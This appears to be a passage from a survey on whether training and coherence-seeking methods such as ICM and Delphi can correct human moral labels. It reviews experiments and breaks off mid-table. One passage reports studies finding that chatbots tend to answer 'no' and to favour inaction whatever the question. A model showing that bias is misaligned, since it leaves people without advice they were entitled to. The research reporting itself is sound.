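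Real networks are therefore under some pressure towards coherence, even when they have room to memorise, but it is less clear whether this leads to better answers. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that the classical theorems of learning theory concern whole classes of models. A learner restricted to a class that cannot fit arbitrary data will probably do about as well on new cases as on old ones. Explaining deep learning requires a comparable theorem for a single simple model picked from a huge class, and they know of none. How simple a function is also depends on the language used to describe it. On their view, a preference for simple functions is a substantive assumption about the subject matter. Mingard and colleagues' complex targets show what happens when that assumption is false.

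Simplicity bias also weakens as the data grow. Marty and colleagues model a network as a learner that minimises

L(model) + N × (excess bits per label)

where N is the number of training examples and the excess is what the model pays for departing from the true shares. They tested this on a task in which the network had to decide whether a handwritten digit was above or below five. Colour gave a simple but unreliable clue, and the digit's shape a better but more complex one. With few examples the networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to shape. In a second version the images carried watermarks, which predicted the label very well but only for a network that learned many separate patterns. There the networks used shape at first and dropped it for the watermarks once they had enough data. The theory predicted the switching points well, with a correlation of .98 between predicted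 and observed sizes of the training set.

Collecting more moral verdicts from the same people would help to average out their random mistakes, but it would also make their fainter prejudices worth learning. Suppose a subtle prejudice takes 30 bits to state and saves a hundredth of a bit per verdict. With 1,000 verdicts, stating it saves only 10 bits, so the shortest description of the data leaves it out. With more than 3,000, it saves more than 30 bits, so the shortest description includes it. The same arithmetic applies to subtle distinctions that should be kept.

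### Right and wrong answers to the same problem

None of these experiments directly tests whether a network trained on both a right and a wrong answer to the same question is more likely to give the right one. Krestnikov (2026) tests this with mathematics problems in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. The paper's fourth version, which appeared in November 2026, retracts part of the first.

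Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one condition the errors were random, so 6x + 15 − 4x might become 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other, the errors followed a consistent false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

Krestnikov compared the probability a model gives the correct solution with the total probability of all the errors that could have appeared. Comparing it with only one error would make the model look biased towards correct solutions even when it isn't. Suppose half the solutions in the data are correct, the rest each contain one of ten equally likely errors, and the model can't predict which error will appear. A model that simply matches these frequencies gives the correct solution 50% and each error 5%, so the correct solution is ten times as likely as any single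 error. On Krestnikov's measure, this model scores exactly 50%. Matching the frequencies also gives the lowest possible loss, so a score above 50% shows a bias towards correct solutions that the loss function doesn't reward.

Models with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution over random errors. In a second collection, where each problem appeared with only one solution, the figure was 59.4%. The single-error comparison had given 77.6%, which exaggerated the preference, measured as the excess over 50%, about threefold. The models still favored correct solutions when there were four different random errors for each one, assigning them 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from matching frequencies.

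When the false solutions followed a consistent rule, by contrast, models preferred the correct solution in between 43.5% and 48.8% of comparisons, depending on their size. Krestnikov attributes the rates below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter, and so easier to produce, and concludes that the models didn't filter out the false rule at all. Instead, their preferences depended on how often the rule was used. When 60% of the solutions used the false rule, the smallest models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%.

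A further experiment tested what makes an error easy to filter. Krestnikov scored the correct answer against a fixed list of about 17 possible errors per problem, and varied the method of choosing errors from that list for the training data. The results below are for models with 474 million parameters. The last row shows a consistent false rule for comparison. That rule allows only one wrong answer per problem, so the correct answer is scored against that answer alone.

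| How the training data picked the wrong answer | Share held by the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By a calculation on all the numbers in the problem, which the models never learned | 54.8% |
| By the last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| By the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.4% |
| By one consistent false rule | 49.9% |

The errors in the second row follow a rule, but the models couldn't learn it, and they gave the correct answer as often as they did when the errors were random. When a single digit identified the error, the models could learn the pattern, and the share of correct answers fell below 50%. The difference between random errors and the one-digit pattern held in models of up to 3 billion parameters.

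The drop may mean that the models became less certain of the correct answer without coming to prefer the false one, but the saved results aren't enough to tell which happened. When only those two answers are counted, the correct one still had 65% of the probability, and much of the remaining probability on the full list went to other errors. The two conditions also didn't use identical problems.

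Krestnikov withdrew three claims from the first version. The first was that consistent errors push the truth below an even share, which turned out to be an effect of length. The second was that models of every size prefer the truth to random errors. On the main set of problems, only the largest of the four original sizes did, although on the second set the effect began at 12 million parameters. The third, and the most important for the idea of correction by compression, was that the preference for truth grows as the false system takes more bits to describe. Two experiments had seemed to support this claim. In one, moving from one false rule to two raised the truth's success in paired comparisons by 32 percentage points, but its share against all the errors together went from 47.9% to 47.8%. In the other, a false rule used a table of 1 to 64 constants, and the correct answer's share rose with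 the table's length only when Krestnikov scored it against a single error. Compression remains a possible explanation of the results, but the experiments don't measure it.

The finding on consistent rules has an exception. When the false rule added one fixed number to the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct, the largest of the original models favored the correct solution 55.6% of the time, and the smallest did so 62.6% of the time. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. The correctness of the remaining steps may matter, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

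Almost all the evidence comes from one family of formal mathematics problems, and even the largest models are far smaller than those in commercial use. A 413-million-parameter model of an older design showed no clear preference for truth. Krestnikov also tried Wikipedia text with the names swapped. Models didn't filter out consistent swaps there either, but random swaps allowed so many possible errors that the measure no longer worked.

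### From arithmetic to moral verdicts

Training on moral data can probably correct scattered mistakes, but the model will probably also learn shared prejudices. This is an inference from work on arithmetic, and the claim about scattered mistakes is less certain because moral choices can have fewer possible answers. A mathematics problem has many wrong answers, so scattered errors divide their probability among them, and the right answer can be the most likely with well under half. This division alone could explain some of the gap in Krestnikov's results, where models at the largest original size produced 53% correct solutions after training on random errors and 36% after training on consistent ones. A choice between two patients has only one wrong answer, so all the mistakes go to that answer and the right one needs a majority among similar cases.

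People's random mistakes probably still leave a majority label for the network to learn. In the larger kidney study, people departed from their usual choice on contested pairs only 12–14% of the time. A network that pools many such pairs, and stops training before it memorises them, should recover the usual choice as its top answer. The labels give a much weaker signal on the closest calls, where they approach an even split and the network's output should do the same.

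A prejudice that most judges share would remain after training, since most of the labels reflect it and more data only makes the pattern clearer. If only 30% of judges hold it, and the data don't show who judged which case, the network shifts its probabilities on the affected cases by roughly that share. Its top answer then stays the same where the other judges agree and changes where they are divided. If the data do identify the judges, even indirectly through their writing style, the network can learn to give each kind of judge the expected answer without resolving the disagreement. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* describes a related process in a toy model. When true statements tend to appear together and false ones tend to appear together, the model learns to separate the two because this helps it predict what comes next.

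Retraining a network on its own answers, one way to bring training closer to reflective equilibrium, can make the problem worse. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), models learning addition performed well even when up to 80% of the training labels were random. They did worse when trained on an earlier round's answers than on randomly corrupted data of similar accuracy, because the model's own mistakes followed patterns.

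One of Krestnikov's side experiments is more encouraging. When the problems with a consistent false rule also included checks that depended on other kinds of mathematics, the smallest models favored the truth in 71% of comparisons, up from 47%, and the largest did so in 61%. Models may be less likely to favor a consistent false rule when it also has to agree with something outside itself. A prejudice about surnames might likewise weaken if the training data tied verdicts on patients to other judgments about fairness. But this is weak evidence, because Krestnikov measured it only with the paired comparison and the truth's advantage was smaller in larger models.

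## Can a search for consistency produce better answers than human labels?

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) for tasks that people can't judge reliably. ICM keeps a language model fixed and adjusts the labels until they fit together, whereas ordinary training adjusts the model to reproduce fixed labels. It needs no human labels, only a pretrained model, which has learned to predict a vast amount of text but hasn't been trained further to act as a chatbot.

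### How the search works

ICM turns each task into a list of claims to label true or false. In arithmetic, a claim is a worked solution to a problem, and "true" means that the solution is correct. The search rates a whole set of labels at once, mainly by how well the model can guess each label from the others. It shows the model every other claim with its label, then the remaining claim without one, and records the probability that the model gives to the label in the set. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the set's mutual predictability:

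P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

Here D is the labelled set, xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label. The highest possible value is zero, and a set comes close to it if its labels follow a pattern the model can learn.

Labelling every claim true is also an easy pattern to pick up. To rule it out, ICM counts contradictions, such as a "true" label on two different answers to the same problem. If I(D) is that count, the full score is

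U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

Wen and colleagues started with α at 50, which gives contradictions very little weight in the score. The count includes each contradictory pair twice, so a pair lowers the score only as much as a drop of 0.04 in P(D) would. Searching on the score alone left many contradictions, so ICM also repairs them directly.

Nobody could try every possible set of labels, because 2,000 claims allow 2²⁰⁰⁰ of them. The search instead gives random labels to about eight claims and then repeats four steps:

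1. Pick a claim, which may or may not have a label already.
2. Give it whichever label the model finds more probable in light of the current labels.
3. If that contradicts an existing label, try every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and choose the pair with the best score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score by Δ, keep it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on.

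The last step lets the search move away from a poor early pattern. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 10 has a 37% chance of being accepted at the first iteration and a 0.04% chance at the thousandth.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposing claims. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether cheating on a software test or writing correct code is more harmless. Exactly one claim in each pair can be true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Two of these sets mix the patterns, for example by favouring honesty and cheating. Of the other two, one favours honesty and correct code, and the other favours lying and cheating. Both are free of contradiction and follow a single pattern, so the search ranks the first higher only because the pretrained model already assigns it a higher probability.

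### Results without human labels

The table compares a Llama 3 model's accuracy with no examples, with external labels, and with labels from ICM. The first task uses questions that people often answer with misconceptions, and the third asks which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless.

| Task | No examples | Outside labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | about 60% | 92.0% (correct answers) | 90.9% |
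| School arithmetic | about 48% | 78.1% (correct answers) | 77.0% |
| Helpfulness | about 50% | 65.5% (one person's choices) | 68.0% |
| Author's gender | about 65% | 80.5% (correct answers) | 79.7% |

Of the tasks tested, judging helpfulness is the most like moral judgment, and ICM did better on it than human labels. But the test's answer key was the majority vote of four people, while each human training label came from one person. So ICM came closer to the majority opinion than individual opinions did, which is what we would expect if it averaged out people's random errors.

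The gender task, which asks which of two blog posts was written by a man, has a factual answer. Five people recruited by Wen and colleagues never contradicted themselves, but they answered only 60% of the test questions correctly. ICM reached about 80%. Removing contradictions can't explain the difference, because the human labels had none. The model had learned something about how men and women write that the annotators hadn't. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, got about 75% from the model on this task with no examples and no search, perhaps because they formatted the question differently. By that figure, the model had most of its advantage over people before the search began.

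Wen and colleagues also designed a task that the search should fail. They made pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, counted that one as better, and asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. Labels that followed the sun rule would have been perfectly consistent, but nothing in the model's training connected a poem's quality with the sun.

Shrivastava and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between its accuracy with no examples and its accuracy with many correct ones, so a good part of the gain comes from making the task clear. Feeding the model's predictions back to it as examples, with contradictions removed between rounds, closed 83–100% of the gap. When the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by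 around ten points, probably by teaching the model something new, while the unsupervised methods, including these simpler ones, gained less, stayed level or collapsed.

They also found a problem with the truthfulness result. Its consistency check requires answers to share a label if they share one in the answer key. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government, and the check requires London, Rome and Moscow to have the same label. A model that can rule out London then has to rule out the other two, even if it couldn't have done so unaided.

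Coherence itself seems to help. Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted correct labels until they were as accurate as ICM's, and models did worse with the corrupted labels than with ICM's. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) found the same with opinion surveys. A model predicted the majority answer in a given country or political group, using other questions with ICM's labels as examples. It was right 71.7% of the time on an international survey and 81.9% on an American one, compared with 71.2% and 81.0% when the examples had the groups' real answers. With equally accurate but less coherent labels, accuracy was about eight points lower on each survey.

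The opposite happened with the models that learned addition, which did worse with an earlier round's mistakes than with random errors. A likely reason is that those models had to learn a skill from the labels, whereas a pretrained model may only need the labels to identify which of its existing concepts to apply. Random errors make the right concept harder to identify than coherent errors do.

### Coherence as probability

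Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole set:

χ = log₂ p(a₁) + log₂ p(a₂ | a₁) + … = log₂ p(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

This assumes that the order of the questions doesn't matter, which is exactly true for an ideal Bayesian reasoner and roughly true for a language model. Since code length is −log₂ of probability, −χ is the description length of the answers, and the most coherent answers take the fewest bits to state.

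Dellsén's version of reflective equilibrium leads to the same choice. In the earlier trolley example, the view that both acts are wrong had a probability of 40%, the view that only pushing is wrong 35%, and the view that both are permissible 25%. These views take 1.3, 1.5 and 2 bits, so the first is the most coherent. But if the probabilities are well founded, the first view gets 1.15 of the two verdicts right on average, and the second gets 1.35. Maximising coherence gives the best chance of being right about everything, but it can lead to fewer correct verdicts on average.

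ICM's score differs from this definition because it predicts each answer from all the others, not only from the earlier ones. Suppose a model considers only two moral outlooks possible, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and they disagree about every case. Given the other answers, the model can predict the remaining one with certainty under either outlook, so both have perfect mutual predictability. Joint probability distinguishes them, because the first outlook's full set of answers has a probability of 90% (0.15 bits) and the second's has 10% (3.3 bits). In practice, ICM still usually produces labels that fit the more probable outlook, because it builds them up from the model's own guesses.

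To find coherent answers, Qiu and colleagues repeatedly pick a question and draw a new answer from the model, given its current answers to the other questions. They show that a debate between two copies of a model, each revising its argument in response to the other's, is this procedure with only two questions. They call the best outcome of such a debate a reflective equilibrium between the two positions. Ideally, the process would extend to every question at once.

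The search resembles the formal philosophical model more closely than ordinary training does, because it can change the judgments themselves. But it has no separate list of principles that someone could read and reject. It also lacks the formal model's faithfulness to a person's starting commitments, and relies on the pretrained model's probabilities instead.

### What the theorem proves

The main theorem concerns a learner that has correct answers to N questions and no answers to many others. It chooses the set of answers with the highest accuracy on the N questions minus a penalty:

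√((2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

L is the description length of the whole set, −χ, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. When the guarantee holds, the penalty is also the largest possible gap between accuracy on all the questions and accuracy on the N with known answers. With 1,000 known answers and a δ of 5%, the penalty is 32 percentage points for a set that takes 100 bits to describe and 15 points for one that takes 20.

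Description length depends on the model that supplies the probabilities. Qiu and colleagues prove that, when δ is very small, the guaranteed minimum accuracy is highest if those probabilities are as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. They recommend a pretrained model because it has learned from the largest sample of data available.

As they acknowledge, this result only raises the guaranteed minimum accuracy. Actual accuracy may be well above that minimum, and another method with a lower minimum may do better on typical problems, but they haven't run that comparison. The theorem also assumes that the learner still has some correct answers to fit. They only conjecture that optimising coherence alone can achieve the same thing, reasoning that a pretrained model has already absorbed many answers.

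For moral questions, the theorem's definition of accuracy matters more than any of this. An answer is accurate if it agrees with one drawn from the process that generates the data. If that process is human writing, the theorem guarantees a degree of agreement with human writing, but it doesn't establish whether human writing is right about morality.

### Too much coherence

Qiu and colleagues tried their procedure on school arithmetic with a small, one-billion-parameter model. In each round, the model answered some of 100 problems again, using its current answers to others as examples. In the setting that worked best, average accuracy over 100 runs rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. The best round of each run, which came near round 20 on average, had a mean accuracy of 45.9%. This suggests that accuracy peaks partway through the search and then falls.

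Much of that decline may come from picking each run's best round, since a round can score highest partly by luck. When Qiu and colleagues repeated the experiment, the best rounds averaged 56.2%, but the average across runs never rose above 45.7% in any round and ended at 44.9%. Picking the best rounds had added about ten points, as much as the whole apparent decline in the first experiment. Accuracy on 200 separate problems rose from 30.5% to a peak of 39.3% and ended at 38.1%.

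Other evidence of over-optimisation is harder to dismiss. In early trials the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow, inaccurate pattern, and Qiu and colleagues had to anchor the sampling to the initial examples to prevent this. In another experiment they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku twelve science questions and four emotional messages, such as one from someone who had just lost a job. Over 2,048 rounds the science answers drifted into the style of the replies to the emotional messages, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". They chose this set-up because it showed the effect most clearly, and two other set-ups gave less consistent results. Still, the experiment shows that answers can become easier to predict from one another without becoming more accurate.

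ICM's labels can also get worse during the search. Shrivastava and colleagues ran its published code with the original settings on the helpfulness task. The labels reached about 75% accuracy, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished labelling 256 claims. On the gender task, accuracy rose to about 65% and then fell to 60%. Stopping early would have helped, and Qiu and colleagues recommend it, but someone has to measure accuracy to know when to stop, and people use these methods when they have no trustworthy answers to measure against.

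### Three harder tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual benchmarks make these methods look better than they are. In those benchmarks, no other pattern stands out more than truth, true and false claims are about equally common, and every claim has a definite answer. They built datasets that lack each of these advantages. They tested a method related to ICM, though not ICM itself, that feeds a model's predictions back to it as examples and produces labels of similar accuracy with much less computation. They also tested probes, which search for a direction in a network's internal activity that separates true claims from false ones, and methods trained on easier questions with known answers.

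To make something other than truth stand out, researchers gave the model two solutions to an arithmetic problem and added that a professor had reached one of the answers, which they picked at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Odd punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense usually by less than two.

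Results were worse in a test with political statements. Canavan and colleagues asked whether each statement was factually correct, but the labels from every method except one, which combined many probes, matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. A search for morally wrong acts could fail in the same way and find acts that sound rude or that one political camp dislikes.

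The test with unbalanced data used sequences of computer commands, some of which installed malicious software. A method's score was how often it rated a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the method that had learned from easier questions scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters but 0.67 with one of 8 billion. On arithmetic, two kinds of probe did as well as usual, or better, when every solution in the training set was wrong, but clearly worse when every solution was right. Records of everyday conduct are likely to be unbalanced too, since most of what people do is permissible.

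The third dataset mixed arithmetic with political claims, for example that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. A good method would give extreme scores to the arithmetic and middling scores to the politics. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

relative confidence = ½·Var(G) / Var(X)

where G is the set of scores on arithmetic and X is an equal mixture of both kinds of score. The value approaches 100% if nearly all the variation comes from within the arithmetic scores, and is 50% if the two kinds have the same distribution. All the methods that worked without labels for these claims stayed below 60%, including some that were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Canavan and colleagues assume that the political claims have no objectively correct label, which a moral realist might dispute. But even a realist shouldn't want a model to be as confident about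 gun rights as it is about a sum.

### What could make the prior better than the labels?

When these methods correct people, the correct answer comes from the pretrained model's prior, the probabilities it has learned from text. Qiu and colleagues argue that conspiracy theories conflict with too much of what the model has learned for a search for coherence to settle on them. The model doesn't have to favour the truth on every question, but the true set of answers must be more coherent than the average set the model would produce. They accept that the search may otherwise end in a coherent set of false answers.

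On moral questions, the prior comes from people, as the labels do. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) ran ICM on two collections of everyday moral judgments. On the first, its labels were at least 81% accurate with all four tested models. On the second, one model's accuracy rose from 67% to 96% on commonsense cases, but only from 49% to 60% on questions about which of two outcomes is more pleasant. Accuracy was measured as agreement with human annotators, so a perfect score would only match the labels. The second collection also leaves out cases on which the annotators disagreed, where a correction would be most useful.

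Alizadeh and colleagues measured prejudice differently. They adapted an existing test that combines 38 statements about human rights with 213 social groups, and counted how often a model gave the wrong answer, such as denying a right to one of the groups. Pretrained models answered wrongly in 12.0% of cases, chatbots in 9.9% and ICM in 4.1%. ICM seems to have made a real correction, but the right answer to each statement is the same for every group, so any method that makes the labels more uniform will do well if the model starts out right about most groups. If the model started out denying a right to most groups, making its labels more uniform could lead it to deny that right to the rest.

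Mahbub and colleagues' survey results also show that coherence determines little without the prior. The same search improved predictions of Democrats' answers when the prompt named Democrats, and of Republicans' answers when it named Republicans. Each party's views fit together well enough for the search to find them, and nothing in the score favours one party over the other. The method did not significantly improve predictions for Nigeria or Russia, and it made them worse for Brazil. Mahbub and colleagues suspect that the training text represents some populations poorly. If a prompt asks what is right without naming a group, the model's answers most likely reflect the outlook of the writers best represented in that text.

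The prior could still be better than a set of labels. It draws on far more people than any team of annotators, so it should average out more of individuals' random mistakes. It also includes what people write when they argue, give reasons and criticise each other, whereas a label records only a verdict. People may also endorse better standards in general than they apply to particular cases. Alizadeh and colleagues found some sign of this, since every model made fewer errors on statements that a group *should have* a right than on statements that the group *has* it. But the change in wording also turns a claim about the world into a claim about ideals, and people often lack rights in practice that they ought to have.

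A model's most dependable advantage over its annotators is probably factual. Many moral mistakes rest on a false belief about what an act will do or what someone is like, and a model may have learned the relevant facts when its annotators haven't, as it had with the blog posts. Correcting the belief can correct the verdict without any new moral insight.

A prejudice that most writers share is a harder case. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that these methods may fail where human beliefs are consistent, prominent and wrong. The search would have no way to find a moral truth that hardly anyone had written about, as with the preference for poems about the sun. If critics had already argued against the prejudice, the search might favor their view even though they were outnumbered. This would require their view to fit so well with what else people wrote about fairness, suffering and the facts that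 the model assigned it a higher probability, as part of a whole outlook, than the prejudice.

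## Are models trained on moral judgments consistent, and does more consistency improve them?

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put a model called Delphi online. Visitors could type in almost any situation and get a moral verdict, and they sent more than four million queries. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021) built Delphi by taking a language model already trained on common-sense questions and training it further on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of everyday situations. The model had 11 billion parameters, more than enough to memorise every judgment.

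Delphi generalized to situations it hadn't seen, matching 92.8% of the crowd's labels. GPT-3, a general language model of the time, matched 60.2%. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports that 0.1% of the training examples (fewer than 2,000) were enough to reach 86.9%. Most everyday verdicts apparently follow patterns that a pretrained model can learn from few examples.

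Delphi could also take context into account. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations that add such details to simple acts. Each time, the added detail shifted Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5% of cases the size of the shift also matched.

These scores measure only agreement with people, so if Delphi ever corrected the crowd, the test counted that as an error.

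### Contradictions and patches

Visitors soon found that some of Delphi's verdicts clashed. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* gives the example that "becoming a robot" was bad but "becoming a cyborg" was acceptable. Someone might defend that difference, but granting human rights to only some social groups is indefensible. Jiang and colleagues checked whether Delphi would grant the same rights to every group, using the 38 rights and 213 groups mentioned earlier. Delphi failed in 1.3% of cases overall. The rate was 6.1% for groups defined by socioeconomic status, such as poor or homeless people, and zero for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation. The overall rate fell to 0.2% when the statements said that a group *should have* a right instead of that it *has* one.

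Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts that some visitors drew racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers from Delphi. The website added a disclaimer within days, and soon required visitors to accept terms before asking questions. Jiang and colleagues also trained a second version, Delphi+, on queries that Delphi had got wrong in the public demo, with new verdicts from crowdworkers. This cut the failure rate on the rights test from 1.3% to 0.7%. The improvement came from new human verdicts on known mistakes rather than from fitting the original 1.7 million verdicts together.

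Another version, Delphi-Hybrid, comes closer to correcting judgments by making them coherent. It paraphrases a situation, breaks it into parts and collects Delphi's verdict on each part. It adds verdicts from ten general moral rules, such as a rule against killing, and links verdicts that should agree or that contradict each other. A solver then looks for the answer that violates the fewest links. In one illustration, Delphi rates shooting a bear as wrong and saving your child as good, and the combined system rates shooting a bear to save your child as morally neutral. The method resembles Internal Coherence Maximization, except that people wrote some of the principles in advance. Jiang and colleagues present it as a proof of concept for combining rules with learned verdicts.

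### Whose principles did Delphi learn?

A model that generalises this well must have learned something like principles. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, 2022) tried to find out which ones by giving Delphi standard questionnaires from moral psychology, reworded to suit its format. They expected that averaging over many annotators might leave Delphi with conflicting principles.

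Delphi accepted the questionnaire's statements and rejected nearly all their direct negations, but it handled the word "sometimes" badly. It seemed to treat "sometimes" as included in "always", whereas people usually take it to mean "sometimes but not always".

Training on many separate verdicts still gave Delphi a recognisable moral outlook. The model ranked personal autonomy above divinity and community, and gave most weight to care and fairness. It accepted every statement that everyone's welfare counts equally, and rejected every statement that harming someone can be justified for a greater good. Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi tends to mirror the principles of the groups its annotators came from. The annotators were mostly American and younger than the general population.

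Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, argue that the answers of such a model can at best resemble a poll of the people who supplied its data. Averaging works for estimating the weight of an ox, they say, because someone can check the ox's weight. They call it a category error to treat morality the same way, since the average moral judgment often reflects the majority view and majorities can be wrong, as with the widespread prejudice against Roma people in parts of Europe. They also object that a description of people's morals should include conflicting views, whereas a model's verdicts prescribe what people should do. They add that moral views change through debate, and that nobody can debate such a model.

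Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi predicts people's judgments, and that they themselves don't necessarily endorse those judgments. They chose to learn from many people's verdicts partly to limit the influence of their own values. They concede that the method picks up shared prejudices. They also point out that Rawls came to think ethics must "work from both ends", with principles also correcting judgments, and they say that Delphi works only from the judgments.

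That concession matters most for correction. The category-error charge is less convincing, because the Roma example doesn't depend on it. If the majority is wrong about Roma people, then a crowd can be mistaken about morality, just as it would misjudge an ox's weight if everyone saw the ox from the same misleading angle. Averaging can't correct either error because both are systematic, though it can still cancel out scattered errors.

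### Rewording the question

General chatbots have largely replaced specialised models like Delphi as a source of moral advice. Researchers have tested whether the chatbots' verdicts stay the same when a question is reworded, and the results depend on what the rewording changes.

Models' moral judgments can change with wording that should make no difference. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers can change when the options are called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of Americans on 22 dilemmas. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however the question was put, a bias people didn't show. A model with this bias can advise against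 an act when asked whether to do it, and against refraining when asked whether to refrain. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) likewise reports that models' stances depended more on whether the sentence was phrased positively or negatively than on the substance of the case.

Cheung and colleagues also found that models favoured inaction more strongly than people do. One possible explanation, which they didn't test, is that using only a model's most likely answer exaggerates a mild preference. If 60% of people prefer inaction in each dilemma, a model that always gives the most likely answer chooses inaction every time.

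Other rewordings keep the events but change how someone tells them. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports the most extensive test. Four models judged who was at fault in 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Altering a trivial detail, or adding or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. This is little more than noise, because the models gave different verdicts on identical text 4–13% of the time. Retelling the story from a more neutral first-person or third-person point of view changed 24.3%. As with the kidney volunteers, verdicts were least stable on close calls, especially where the model had blamed nobody.

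Changing the instructions affected the verdicts even more. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation before the verdict, or moved the instructions to a different part of the prompt, the verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time. There were five possible verdicts, so some of the disagreements are small, such as between blaming one party and blaming both.

Some differences between a model's answers aren't inconsistencies. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested whether adding sentences such as "They've done this kind of thing before" would sway the models. But a history of bad behaviour is evidence about who is at fault, and a good judge might take it into account. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini, about witnesses to crimes committed by strangers, friends or relatives. The models nearly always answered that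 it is right to report the crime, but often predicted that people wouldn't report someone close to them. The paper treats this as an inconsistency, but the two answers are compatible, since people often fail to do what is right. When asked what they themselves would do, the models mostly gave the answer they had called right.

The same problem affects the most striking figure in this literature, a contradiction rate of 78%. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) tested whether models reason consistently within one school of ethics. The schools were deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules; utilitarianism, which judges them by their effects on well-being; and virtue ethics, which looks at the character of the person acting. For each school, the researchers framed each of four scenarios in three ways. They translated the answers into formal logic, with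 symbols for what is obligatory or permissible, and checked each pair of answers for conflicts.

The 78% is 7 of 9 pairs, from three small open models judging one scenario in deontological terms. In it, someone lies to their dying mother, who has dementia and keeps asking for her dead husband. Across all the scenarios, the tables show conflicts in 9 of 36 pairs for deontology, 7 of 36 for utilitarianism and 3 of 36 for virtue ethics, or about 18% overall. (The paper's own averages for utilitarianism and virtue ethics, 22% and 14%, are higher than its tables imply.)

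Some of those conflicts are doubtful too. In the paper's example about the dying mother, the lie could be seen as compassionate according to both answers, and the verdict depends on weighing several considerations. The conflict is that the verdict is based on "motivations and consequences" in one answer and on an obligation to weigh honesty against harm in the other. Nokhiz and colleagues themselves write that these statements "do not completely align". In a utilitarian example about library funding, one prompt includes the claim that helping small branches does the most good, and another includes the claim that an even split would reduce total library use. A utilitarian should respond differently to those two claims.

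Nokhiz and colleagues argue that a model must be coherent before anyone can align it with human values. Their experiment is too small to support that, but the larger studies leave little doubt that these models' verdicts depended on things that shouldn't matter. All the models tested are older or smaller than the strongest ones of late 2026, so current models may differ in their rates of inconsistency.

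### Rewarding good arguments

If verdicts change with the wording, an obvious remedy is to train a model to reason better about them. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, hoping that a model that argued well would also judge well.

They drew 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*, and used a logic solver to check that each one contained two duties that a person could fulfil separately but not together. A small language model, Gemma-4 4B, then argued each dilemma from one of five ethical frameworks. It wrote eight answers to each prompt and judged which argument was better in every pair. It saw each pair in both orders, and if its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Reinforcement learning then made the model more likely to write the kind of answer that won.

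De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested the model, before and after training, on questions unlike those in its training data. They also tested the original model with four worked examples in the prompt, chosen to suit each test.

| What the test measured | Before | After training | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
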